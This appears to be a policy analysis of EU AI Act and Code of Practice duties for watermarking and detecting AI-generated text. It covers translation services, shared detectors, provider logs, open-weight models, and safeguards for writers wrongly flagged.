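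A more serious risk is that providers would tune their watermarks to the published test. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping some of the texts and rewriting programs secret and replacing them each year. The AI Office wouldn't need a new law to begin, because the Code already provides for common benchmarks endorsed by the Office. Making publication compulsory for companies outside the Code would probably require legislation.

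### Marking by translation services

Requiring translation services to mark their output would close a large gap, since a translated text usually loses its original mark. But the new mark would show only that a machine translated the text. Suppose a service translates 10,000 articles, of which AI wrote 1,000. Even if the detector found the service's mark every time, nine out of ten marked articles would have human authors.

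Requiring marks on AI translations would mostly harm authors who use AI to translate their own work, because some readers would take the mark as evidence that they hadn't written it. The marks would also be weak, and people could avoid them by using an open translation program. The exception for AI translations therefore seems right, even though it still lets people strip provenance from AI-generated text by translating it.

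A narrower duty would require a translation service to pass on any mark it finds in the source. For files, this is close to the existing Code, under which signatories should already preserve metadata where they can. A service that receives a Word document with a valid AI record could attach a record to the translation stating that the source was AI-generated. This would take little work and wouldn't affect people who wrote their own documents.

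For pasted text, the service would first have to run a watermark detector. If the detector caught 92% of the AI articles in the example at a 1% false positive rate, the service would mark 920 AI translations and 90 human ones, which is far better than marking all 10,000. But 92% is OpenAI's figure for unedited texts of 400 tokens, and many texts are shorter. The service would also have to send its customers' private documents to several AI companies, or obtain detectors that those companies prefer to keep private. No provider has shown that this works, so it makes more sense as a trial than as a legal duty.

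### Shared and public detectors

Someone with a suspicious paragraph now has to guess which company's model wrote it. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common access method that passes a text to the right detectors, a "signpost" in the text that identifies the right detector, a shared detector run by a group of companies, or something equivalent.

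Puccetti suggests a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that providers could join voluntarily. It would look for signed metadata first and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. He also describes a looser arrangement in which several trusted third parties offer the same service. That would require less standardisation from providers, but users would have several places to check and might get different answers.

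Checking a text with every detector raises the overall false positive rate, as STEAM's repeated tests do. To keep that rate at 0.1% with 20 independent detectors, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.005%, so each would miss more marked texts.

A signpost avoids most of this problem because only one detector has to run. But in a pasted paragraph, the signpost has to be another pattern in the text, and rewriting can destroy it too. It may also be easier to forge than the main watermark, because anyone can read it. If the signpost disappeared while some of the watermark survived, a system that relied on signposts would never run the right detector. For reworded text, a common access method is safer, provided that the threshold accounts for the number of detectors.

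The other choice is who may use the detectors. Public access would give ordinary readers what the Act promises and let outside researchers check the companies' figures. It would also let a manager or a teacher run thousands of texts through a detector and act on the false positives. Unlimited use can also help people defeat or imitate a mark, so the Code encourages limits on the number of requests.

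A public detector with a very strict threshold would be a reasonable compromise. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 100 of a million human-written texts, compared with 10,000 at 1%. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, textGrain's detection rate on unedited 400-token texts would drop from 92% to about 50%, but the public could trust a positive result more. Experts could keep a more sensitive version. Since a watermark detector doesn't need to run the language model, large providers should be able to afford the extra computing.

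### Searching provider logs

Log search is the most promising way to detect paraphrased AI text, and requiring providers to offer it would expose many rewrites that defeat watermarks. But companies would then have to keep an enormous collection of private writing, so the Code makes logging optional and requires safeguards. A provider that logs text must log only outputs, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose.

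These safeguards protect privacy but make the log less useful as evidence. A person who wants to hide an AI text can ask to have it deleted from the log. And because the log excludes requests, it can't be used to clear a student who asked a chatbot only to proofread an essay. A log of outputs alone is therefore riskier for honest users than one that also stores requests, even though it holds less of their data.

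A general duty to keep logs would be hard to justify for school essays or product reviews. It makes more sense for closed systems, such as a chatbot that a university provides for coursework. Puccetti expects such systems to spread in education, with tutors able to see the logs. Students would know about the log beforehand, it would be small enough to search accurately, and the tutor could read the whole exchange. The log wouldn't cover a student who used another chatbot.

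### Duties on open-weight models

The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but its rules are lighter for free and open-source software. Open-source providers only have to advise users, in their documentation, not to tamper with metadata, rather than forbid it. WITNESS listed the requirements for open-weight models among the areas that needed strengthening.

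A company that offers the public a chatbot built on an open model is a provider, with the same duty to mark its output as Google or OpenAI. It can apply the watermark on its own servers. Enforcing this duty would reach many people who use open models through a website or an app, without restricting the models. Ready-made marking software from the model's developer would lower the cost for small companies.

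People who run a model on their own computers are much harder to regulate, because they control the software that chooses the words. Puccetti recommends structural marking for open-weight models, since the signal then comes with the weights. But it is a weak basis for a legal duty, because by his own ratings the signal is fainter than an ordinary watermark's, it depends more on text length, and outsiders can learn to imitate it. People also retrain open models, which may unintentionally weaken the signal. A requirement to publish only permanently marked models would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. It would heavily burden researchers and small companies, while models that are already available would stay in use.

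### A missing mark is not proof of human authorship

Neither the Act nor the Code forbids treating a negative detector result as proof that a person wrote a text. Such a ban would fit the evidence better than any other duty considered here. If a tenth of a group of translated texts came from AI, and a detector catches 2.5% of those at a 1% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that a text came from AI only from 10% to 9.9%.

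The rule would be easiest to enforce if it applied to what detectors display and to formal decisions. A detector could report "no mark found", with the main reasons a mark might be missing, but never "human-written". A university, court or employer could not cite the result as proof that a person wrote the text. Anthropic and OpenAI already give similar warnings, so they have little reason to object, and changing a message on a screen costs almost nothing. The law couldn't stop readers from privately drawing the wrong conclusion.

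Honest writers also need protection when a detector finds a mark in their work. The mark may come from a chatbot that translated or polished the text, so an institution that relies on it should have to hear the writer's explanation and look at drafts or other evidence. The Code already lets anyone who uses a detector download a signed record of the result, with the time of the test and a hash of the text. An accused student could ask for that record and check whether the university tested the essay as submitted or a version that someone had since translated or corrected.
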